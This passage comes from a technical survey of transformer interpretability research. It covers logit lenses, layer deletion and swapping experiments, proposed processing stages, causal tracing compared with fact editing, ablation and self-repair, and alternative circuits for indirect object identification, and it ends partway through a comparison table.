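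The survey gives a similar warning about transcoders. The simple formula for one feature's influence on another is exact for the transcoder, but it holds for the original model only to the extent that the transcoder is accurate. No one has worked out how large the resulting errors in an attribution graph can be. Even when a transcoder can successfully replace the MLPs, further tests are needed to show that both compute the result in the same way.

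Researchers train transcoders to reconstruct MLP outputs and hope that this also gives good attribution graphs. When Draye and colleagues instead trained directly for a high replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy.

Shi and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to decompose the model's own weights instead of training a substitute. In toy models, one such method recovered known mechanisms spread over several layers. A later version split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple components. The model used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 of them, and this number stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for more components, whereas transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. But each component belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers still have to work out which components in different layers form one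 mechanism. The decomposition was also incomplete, because removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components drastically changed the model's output.

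## What do explanations organised by layer get right?

Researchers who compare whole layers, instead of tracing individual mechanisms, have found regular changes with depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported one of the earliest of these findings in 2019, two years before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads. They trained probes on BERT, an early Google transformer that reads text in both directions. From earlier to later layers, linguistic information became available in roughly the order of a classical language-processing pipeline: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

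### A provisional prediction at every layer

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does not require training a probe. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream after layer $\ell$, as if that layer were the last:

$$\tilde{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. For the prompt about the Colosseum, the lens might give "the" after layer 10, "Italy" after layer 20 and "Rome" after layer 30.

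The logit lens treats later layers as if they added nothing. If "Rome" gets a low probability at layer 10, the information may still be there in a form that later layers convert. The method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) allows for this by training a small translation step for each layer.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to short stories about families. One story explains that Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the next word should be "daughter". The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In every model, the lens began to give words for family members a very high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The depth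 varied between model families but was consistent within each one.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much a model depends on having each layer in its place. They used four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, and did not retrain them after a change. They either deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. Deleting layer 4, for example, meant that layer 5 received the residual stream as layer 3 had left it, while swapping layers 3 and 4 meant that layer 4 ran first. They measured how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same on ordinary text.

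Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when layers were deleted or swapped. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and spread the probability over many different tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

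*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had reported a similar result for deleting layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely changed how well the model predicted text.

The residual stream helps explain this tolerance, because deleting a layer removes only one term from the sum. Image networks with residual connections are also robust to deletion, while comparable networks without them are not. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is different because it acts as an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into the form that the other layers use. Without it, those layers don't get the current token's identity in a form they can use.

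### Four proposed stages

The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose that models process text in four stages. They looked for evidence of the stages in 16 models from five families:

| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joins tokens into words and names | heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | builds features of meaning | probes for word meaning become more accurate |
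| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turns features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote specific tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | removes unsuitable candidates | neurons that suppress specific tokens become common |

To study the first stage, they examined words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "refurbishments". In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, one attention head in layer 2 carried information from the earlier pieces to the last one and attended most strongly to the first piece. It did not show this pattern on other token sequences.

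For the second stage, they trained probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. At that depth, the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens, so these layers seemed to contain information about meaning that the model had not yet turned into a prediction.

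The evidence for the third stage comes from neurons whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. These neurons begin to appear around the middle layers and are densest about 85% of the way through the model. Lad and colleagues trained probes on such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, which suggests that many components contribute to the prediction.

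To test the fourth stage, the researchers ran each of five consecutive layers twice (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on). When the repeated layers were in the second half of the stack, the model's final predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The results of Curth and colleagues suggest that the last stage, which sharpens predictions on average, may not do so on every task. In almost all the models, predictions on the family stories became more concentrated and then spread out again in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last layer. The prompt format may have caused part of this drop, because the model had been trained to expect a different one.

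Researchers also divide the layers in different ways. Curth and colleagues describe one proposal with three stages, in which the model mixes information from the context, compresses it and then refines it for the task. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) instead divides the layers into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization stages. The aim is to save computation by retraining only the layers of the stage that limits performance on a task.

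The disagreement is less surprising if the stages overlap. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. They called the four stages a framework in the preprint, but a hypothesis in the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025).

### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

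In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute, mainly on ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later layers' outputs substantially. Layers in the second half mattered about as much for the prediction as those in the first, but skipping one had little effect on the outputs of later layers.

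The researchers then skipped a layer only at earlier positions and looked for changes at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half caused almost no changes, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that the circuits that carry information between positions in Llama 3.1 70B, including induction circuits, mainly use layers in the first half. The second half seems mostly to refine the prediction for the current position.

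Csordás and colleagues also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one about halfway through the large model. They conclude that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But the maps only compare what the residual streams contain, so two models could match well and still compute that content differently.

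If a model solves a problem in steps, problems with more steps should require more layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later computations:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

The score multiplies each layer's number by its effect and adds the results, so effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in layers 1, 2 and 3 give 1.5, while effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

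*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the analysis to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, and again found that the models underused their depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) cites nine studies concluding that many layers are redundant or make only small changes. Its own analysis finds that most layers do not build new results from earlier ones.

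Curth and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion. Their stories require the model to combine between two and ten relationships, and the answer is always a single token. The earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of longer answers, which could hide differences at the tokens where the model does the reasoning.

In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer first appeared in logit lens readings several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Patching experiments also suggested that models used more layers to combine information from different words when the chain of relationships was longer. This pattern was clearer in models trained further on the task. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from the original models limited, but it casts doubt on the idea that models always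 use the same number of layers regardless of a problem's difficulty.

### Measuring what layers do only together

Layers could also be useful without depending on each other, if each one improved the prediction separately. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, developed a measure to test this. Let $x$ be the stream and $g_i(x)$ what layer $i$ adds to it. If layer $j$ runs after layer $i$, the part of its output that depends on layer $i$ is

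$$\delta_{ij} = g_j\bigl(x + g_i(x)\bigr) - g_j(x)$$

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2. Layer $i$ always adds 2, and layer $j$ adds any amount by which the stream exceeds 3. When both run, the stream goes from 2 to 4 to 5, so layer $j$ adds 1. Without layer $i$, the stream stays at 2 and layer $j$ adds nothing. So $\delta_{ij}$ is 1, and all of layer $j$'s output depends on layer $i$.

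For a larger set of layers $T$, Kim and Lim run every subset $S$ of the set, skip the other layers in it, and combine the results:

$$U_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} F^S(x)$$

Here $F^S(x)$ is the stream after the layers in $S$ have run. The alternating signs cancel whatever a smaller group of the layers contributes on its own. For the two layers in the example, the sum is 5 − 4 − 2 + 2 = 1, which is $\delta_{ij}$ again.

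Kim and Lim divided the size of this joint component by the size of what the last layer in the group normally writes. They measured it for groups of two to six neighbouring layers, in seven models at different points in their training. The table gives results for four of the models, from the earliest available version to the final one:

| Model | Two layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
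| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

If layers refined the prediction independently, all these values would be close to zero. The values can exceed 1 because the joint component can point in a different direction from the rest of what the layer writes, so they are not percentages of the layer's output.

Subtracting the joint component from the stream also made the models predict text worse than subtracting a random vector of the same size did. This was true for every model and group size, and in the largest models the difference was more than a hundredfold.

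These results are strong evidence against fully independent layers, but the exact values should be treated with caution. To calculate them, Kim and Lim had to run layers with up to five of the preceding layers removed. A layer run this way receives inputs unlike those it received in training, so part of the measured dependence may come from its response to unusual input.

The results are compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later layers have little influence on one another. In Pythia-410M, the joint computation was concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. Across the seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to do less joint computation.

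### Why swapping neighbours does little harm

Kim and Lim's definition also helps to explain why models tolerate swaps better than deletions. After layers $i$ and $j$ have run, the stream is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{normal order:}\quad & x + g_i(x) + g_j(x) + \delta_{ij} \\
\text{swapped:}\quad & x + g_i(x) + g_j(x) + \delta_{ji} \\
\text{layer } i \text{ deleted:}\quad & x + g_j(x)
\end{aligned}
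$$

A swap keeps what each layer would have written on its own and changes only the part that depends on the order. Deleting layer $i$ also removes that layer's own contribution. In the numerical example, the normal result is 5, the swapped result is 4 and the result without layer $i$ is 2, so the swap does less damage even though it completely breaks layer $j$'s dependence on layer $i$.

Swapping two neighbouring layers also preserves most dependencies. A 24-layer model has 276 pairs of layers, and the swap reverses the order of only one. If a previous-token head is in layer 3 and the induction head that uses it is in layer 7, no single swap of neighbours can put them in the wrong order.

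Lad and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the exact boundaries between layers matter little, but they don't show that a model could run its layers in any order. The broad order seems to matter more. Qwen models of different sizes match best at the same relative depth, and a circuit can't work if a component runs before the ones it depends on. How well a model tolerates small changes in the order also depends on how it was built. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), a model that runs the same layers repeatedly was more sensitive to the order than models that had gained layers during training.

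### Tracing a probe back to its sources

Anyone who wants to monitor or steer a model through its residual stream has to choose a layer. The choice matters because a change to the stream can have a large effect at one layer and almost none at another, as in Okamoto and Sarti's experiment on inferred expertise. A layer number is useful in such cases even if many earlier layers contributed to what researchers find there.

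Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, developed a way to trace those contributions. They trained probes for toxic language, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they chose the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rose most steeply. Counting from zero, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

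They then drew attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Instead of the logit of the next token, these graphs explain the probe's score, the dot product of the stream and the probe's direction $\theta$:

$$S_\theta(x_\ell) = \theta^\top x_\ell$$

Much of the toxicity probe's score at layer 22 was predictable from two features in the first layer. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The graphs suggest that the model picks up much of the relevant information from individual words at the start, though researchers who had only the probe might conclude that it recognises toxicity in layer 22.

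They also suggest that the probe partly detects offensive words, although the researchers designed the data to separate toxic intent from keywords. For truthfulness, the most informative features were mostly in the middle layers. Some of these features helped detect false statements about geography by responding to place names, which are not specific to falsehood.

For each concept, Palit and colleagues compared the graphs for neighbouring layers on one representative prompt. The features changed quickly in the early layers. Starting somewhere between layers 8 and 12, neighbouring graphs shared about 90% of their features. By then, most of the features the probes depended on were present, well before the toxicity score rose most steeply.

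To check the graphs, the researchers removed features that appeared in the graph for the toxicity probe but not in the graph for the next token. The probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's most likely next token never changed. When they removed features found only in the graph for the next token, that token changed on every prompt, while the probe's score barely changed. A probe can therefore detect information that has little to do with the model's next token. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

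The tests support the claim that these features contribute to the probe's score, but they don't support every step in the graphs. Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps of the original computation, so the evidence that the score originates in the first layer is weaker than the evidence that the features affect it.

### Stages and circuits together

The same layers can be described both by stage, meaning which kinds of components are common at that depth, and by circuit, meaning which components depend on which. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token heads of the indirect object circuit are in layers 2 and 4, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. This fits the proposed order, in which models first combine information from neighbouring tokens and later promote specific answers. But knowing the stage of layers 4 and 5 would not reveal that an induction head in layer 5 uses the output of a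 particular head in layer 4.

The stages also have exceptions. Attention to nearby tokens is most common in early layers, but Saanum and colleagues found an important previous-token head in layer 13 of a Qwen model. Researchers who looked for such heads only in the first stage would miss it.

Csordás and colleagues found both patterns in Llama 3.1 70B. Besides skipping layers, they removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the resulting changes spread. When they measured the effects at later positions in the text, they found strong direct links between a few isolated pairs of layers, some of them far apart. They interpret these as mechanisms similar to induction heads. So a model whose second half mostly refines predictions can still contain circuits that span many layers.

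The two views make different predictions if a stage is taken to mean a group of interchangeable layers. Swapping layers 4 and 5 in GPT-2 small, which contain the linked pair of heads that *Talking Heads* examined, would test this. The swap should do little harm on any text if the layers are interchangeable, but if the circuit account is right, the induction head in layer 5 should attend less reliably to the right token on repeated random text, because it now runs before one of its previous-token heads. The induction heads in layer 6 should be affected less, because they still run after both layers. An average over ordinary text, like the one Lad and colleagues used, could easily hide such a specific effect.

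Researchers could also train many models of the same size from different random starting points and record where their induction circuits form. If the stage determines where a circuit can form, its heads should appear at similar depths in every model. If only dependence matters, the depths could vary widely as long as each previous-token head comes before the induction heads that use it. In Musat and colleagues' three-layer models, the circuit could form in any of the three possible pairs of layers, but models that small have little room for stages.

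## When a test points to a component or a layer, is the computation there?

Researchers usually test both circuit-based and layer-based descriptions of a model by restoring a value, editing some weights or removing a component, and seeing how the output changes. If an intervention has a large effect, the output depends on what was changed, but the model may still do the relevant computation elsewhere. Factual recall is a useful case because researchers have tried two kinds of intervention on the same facts and compared the results.

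### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used causal tracing in 2022 to find out where a model keeps its knowledge of a fact. The method is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Researchers run the model normally and save its internal values. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
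2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back the saved value at one token position and one layer.

The tracing effect is the probability that the third run recovers:

$$\text{effect}_{t,\ell} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, value restored at } t, \ell) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

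Repeating this for every position $t$ and layer $\ell$ gives a map of where restored values matter. Averaged over many facts, the map pointed to MLPs in early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which early MLPs add information about the subject at that position.

A peak in the map indicates a range of layers rather than a single layer, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten. A restored MLP output also includes anything the MLP passed on from earlier layers, so the model may not have looked up the fact in that MLP.

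### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues used the map to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. It treats the MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory. The input to this matrix at the last subject token is a key $k$, which represents the subject, and $Wk$ is the value that the memory returns. A simplified version of the edit is

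$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

where $v^*$ is a value that leads to the new answer. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. A key at right angles to $k$ still returns its old value, because its dot product with $k$ is zero. The full method also uses statistics about the keys of other subjects.

In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, ROME edits the MLP in layer 6 by default. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over the MLPs in several layers. Both methods change the model's answers about facts. This seems to confirm the tracing results, which pointed to these MLPs.

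### Tracing hardly predicts where to edit

The original comparison averaged over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its tracing effect is large. For many facts, those layers were outside the ones ROME and MEMIT edit (4–9). The tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 for some facts and in layers 16–20 for others.

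The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.98, for example, the score is 0.96/0.98, or about 98%.

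ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there tended to be slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

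These percentages may exaggerate the mismatch. Edits succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried editing methods and tasks with more varied results. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were:

| Task | Input | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | normal prompt | make "Sweden" more likely |
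| Tracing reversal | normal prompt | make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | normal prompt | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | normal prompt | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | prompt with a noisy subject | make "Spain" more likely |

They combined these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation, so tracing had more room to help. Tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The clearest positive relationship was for fine-tuning on fact forcing, the task that most resembles causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

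The pattern also held for a second model, a second set of facts and another way of localising them. All these experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model's internal values carry information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit to the weights can best alter the answer. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

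The answers can differ because information accumulates across layers. An edit to one MLP may override what five or ten other layers wrote. Later heads that read the subject's position receive the sum of all earlier outputs, so a large enough vector from any earlier MLP could change what they extract. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some of them do.

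They found this explanation puzzling because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters the stream should matter. Lad and colleagues later found that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers, which makes the explanation less puzzling for edits a layer or two away. This finding does not explain why edits work over most of the model's depth.

The distinction is a defence of tracing, but it also removes one of the main reasons to believe tracing results. Many studies had tested a proposed location by changing the model there and checking whether its behaviour changed as expected. If editing tests something different from tracing, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the location was right.

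Tracing and editing do agree about the token position. Tracing highlights the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there than at another token. But this agreement is also based on averages, and the mismatch between layers went unnoticed because only averages were compared.

### Can a successful edit identify a location?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the value of such evidence on a different behaviour, answering questions truthfully. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

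The study started from an existing method, inference-time intervention. This method trains a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes an answer, the method adds a vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.

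Applying the method to heads selected by probes made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch then applied the same method to 16 random selections of 16 heads each. The probe-selected heads did much better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), while the random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

But the method derives both the choice of heads and the edit from the same internal values. If a probe on a head is inaccurate, the vector for that head may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail because it is a bad edit. For a fairer test, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With $r$ as the residual stream after a layer's heads have written to it, the edited stream is

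$$r' = r + (a^\top o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, $H$ is the set of heads to edit, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. The vector $b_h$ is the change to that head's output, and $a$ sets the strength of that change for a given input. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ to make truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones.

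These edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all heads in the model. Editing the random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

A successful edit at one head is therefore weak evidence that truthfulness is located there, because the same edit would have succeeded at several others. The trained edits may not test location at all, which is a further reason not to infer one from a successful edit. A powerful enough edit might install a new mechanism instead of using an existing one. The formula also restricts only where the edit writes. The edit's strength depends on $a^\top o$, which includes every head in the layer, so an edit "at one head" can use information from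 the other 31.

The selected heads' one remaining advantage was that editing them improved multiple-choice scores slightly more than editing random heads did. These scores measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, and those probabilities can change without affecting what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special connection to what the model "knows", but they don't consider the difference rigorous evidence.

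Large changes during training don't reliably show where a computation happens either. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models for sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how much the attention patterns in each layer changed, then used a gradient-based method to estimate which connections the model needed for the task. The layers whose attention changed most were generally not those with the most important components. One possible reason is that a head's attention can change just because an earlier layer sends it different input.

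### Removal and self-repair

If changing a component says little about where a computation normally happens, removing it might seem safer. But other components can compensate for the loss in the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. If other heads add 1.5 more once it is gone, the measured effect is

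$$2 - 1.5 = 0.5$$

so the ablation makes the head look only a quarter as important as its direct contribution. Neither number is wrong. The head contributes 2 in the normal run, and the model loses 0.5 without it.

The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small affect the prediction mostly when the main name movers are missing. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which ablating an important attention layer led another layer to take over part of its function.

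Some compensation doesn't require a backup component. Models normalise the residual stream when a component reads from it, so removing one large term makes the others larger after normalisation. If the stream is (3, 4), dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the 4 leaves (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). The first entry has grown from 0.6 to 1, although the component that wrote it still writes the same thing.

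Self-repair also makes it risky to test components one at a time. If either of two heads can supply the answer, removing just one does nothing, so the test misses both. If the model needs both, removing either destroys the answer, and each head seems responsible for the whole effect. Removing the heads both separately and together distinguishes these cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads.

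### Compensation during training

Heads can also take over from each other when researchers change the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) developed a method for estimating how much each training text strengthens a particular head. They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating those texts made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen texts had little effect.

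In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads' induction scores changed by no more than about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving like an induction head, while other heads became stronger. Someone who monitored only that head might conclude that the model had lost much of its ability to do induction, when other heads were now doing part of it.

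This is not self-repair in the strict sense, because the heads' weights changed during retraining. The researchers call the observation preliminary and tentatively relate it to model size. If they are right, results about individual heads in very small models can't be assumed to hold in larger ones.

The same experiments illustrate a problem with attributing an ability to a component. In-context learning developed more slowly when the researchers slowed the formation of induction heads, and faster when they sped up that formation. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens. They regard these results as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But the influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX and XML code, and might also have trained other components that use earlier text. The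 researchers concede that such a hidden cause remains possible.

### Comparing a head with its neighbour

An ablation result is easier to interpret if researchers also remove other components for comparison. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the strongest induction head from several small models, then removed 24 random heads one at a time as a control, and measured the effects on an artificial copying task. The induction head mattered significantly more than random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models.

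He then removed the MLP in the same layer as the induction head. This hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. Someone who tested only MLPs might therefore have attributed copying to the MLP.

Removing an MLP can disrupt copying even though the MLP does not do the copying. An MLP can't move information between positions, so it can't fetch the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing it may instead damage input that many later components need. An MLP is also much larger than a single attention head, so we would expect removing it to do more damage in general. Removing MLPs in other layers and comparing the damage would show whether this one has a special role in copying.

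Another result supports the more specific role of the induction head. Saldaña Ulloa measured how much better Pythia-160M predicts real words than impossible strings of letters. Removing the strongest induction head impaired copying but left this difference almost unchanged, at 4.36 bits per byte compared with 4.32 before. Repeating the test with the MLP removed would help show whether its removal damages copying in particular or the model in general.

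### A bottleneck in the first layer

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports an especially dramatic effect of ablation. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification, induction and factual recall. For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance, and counted how many removals this took:

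| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall figures are for facts that all models in a family could recall. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in layer 0, the first layer. Ablation there reduced accuracy on these facts by 97.2% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 92.8% in the one with 7 billion.

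Heads in the first layer read the embeddings before any other component has processed them, and all later layers depend on what these heads output. Removing one can therefore ruin an answer that the model retrieves much later. The test result shows a bottleneck that the computation has to pass through, but it doesn't show that these models store their facts in that one head.

Two other results support this interpretation. The most important head for indirect object identification was in layer 0 in both models, although this task requires no stored facts, since both names are in the prompt. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic on ordinary text in all eight of their models. In Venkatesh's control, removing a random head in a middle layer did no damage on the indirect object task. This shows that the damage depends on which head is removed, but not that it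 is specific to the task.

Patching the head's output between prompts about two countries could show whether the output carries information that distinguishes the countries. But the association between country and capital could still be in the weights of another component, as in the Colosseum example.

### Why the two model families differ

Venkatesh attributes the difference to the attention mechanism. In Pythia, every head has its own query, key and value weights. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects six heads.

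This may explain part of the difference in the counts. If each removal disables a shared set of values, six removals can affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads Venkatesh removed from Pythia-1.4B in the induction test. The Qwen circuit would then be more concentrated when we count shared values, but not necessarily when we count heads.

The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For factual recall, he used question-and-answer prompts for Qwen and sentence-completion prompts for Pythia. To isolate the effect of the attention mechanism, researchers would have to train matching models with and without shared keys and values.

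Some of the reported results are inconsistent. In the results table, one removal is enough to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but one passage in the text gives the number as eight. The text also attributes the drops of 97.2% and 92.8% to removing a single set of shared values, while the table caption attributes them to removing all attention heads in layer 0. If the caption is right, the drops still show that layer 0 matters, but they are much weaker evidence for a bottleneck in a single head.

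Venkatesh also finds "no measurable induction circuit" in Pythia-160M, which conflicts with the other two studies of this model. Chen, Luo and Pan saw an induction head form in it, and Saldaña Ulloa found a head with an induction score of 0.978 whose removal significantly impaired copying.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Venkatesh's sequences repeat only one token before the model has to predict the next one, while the test sequences in the training study repeat a block of 8 to 20 tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens match, so the longer repetitions should produce a stronger response. In Venkatesh's data, a head in Pythia-160M also puts an average of 0.67 of its attention on the right place. The model may therefore have heads that find the match but fail to use it for the prediction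 in his test.

The two studies that found induction in this model differ on which head is most important. Chen, Luo and Pan targeted head 10 in layer 5, which they selected early in training, while Saldaña Ulloa found that head 6 in layer 4 was the strongest in the finished model. Differences in training stage or scoring method could explain this.

### Several circuits for one task

Even a carefully tested circuit may not be the only one that passes the test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform indirect object identification. Their method learns which connections between components to keep, by minimising

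$$\text{loss} = F + \lambda_1 S + \lambda_2 C + \lambda_3 O$$

$F$ is high if the circuit fails to reproduce the model's behaviour, and $S$ penalises circuits with many connections. $C$ penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. The new term, $O$, penalises connections that an earlier search used. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each penalty.

The researchers obtained two circuits that both chose the right name in every test prompt:

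| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |
| Number of connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
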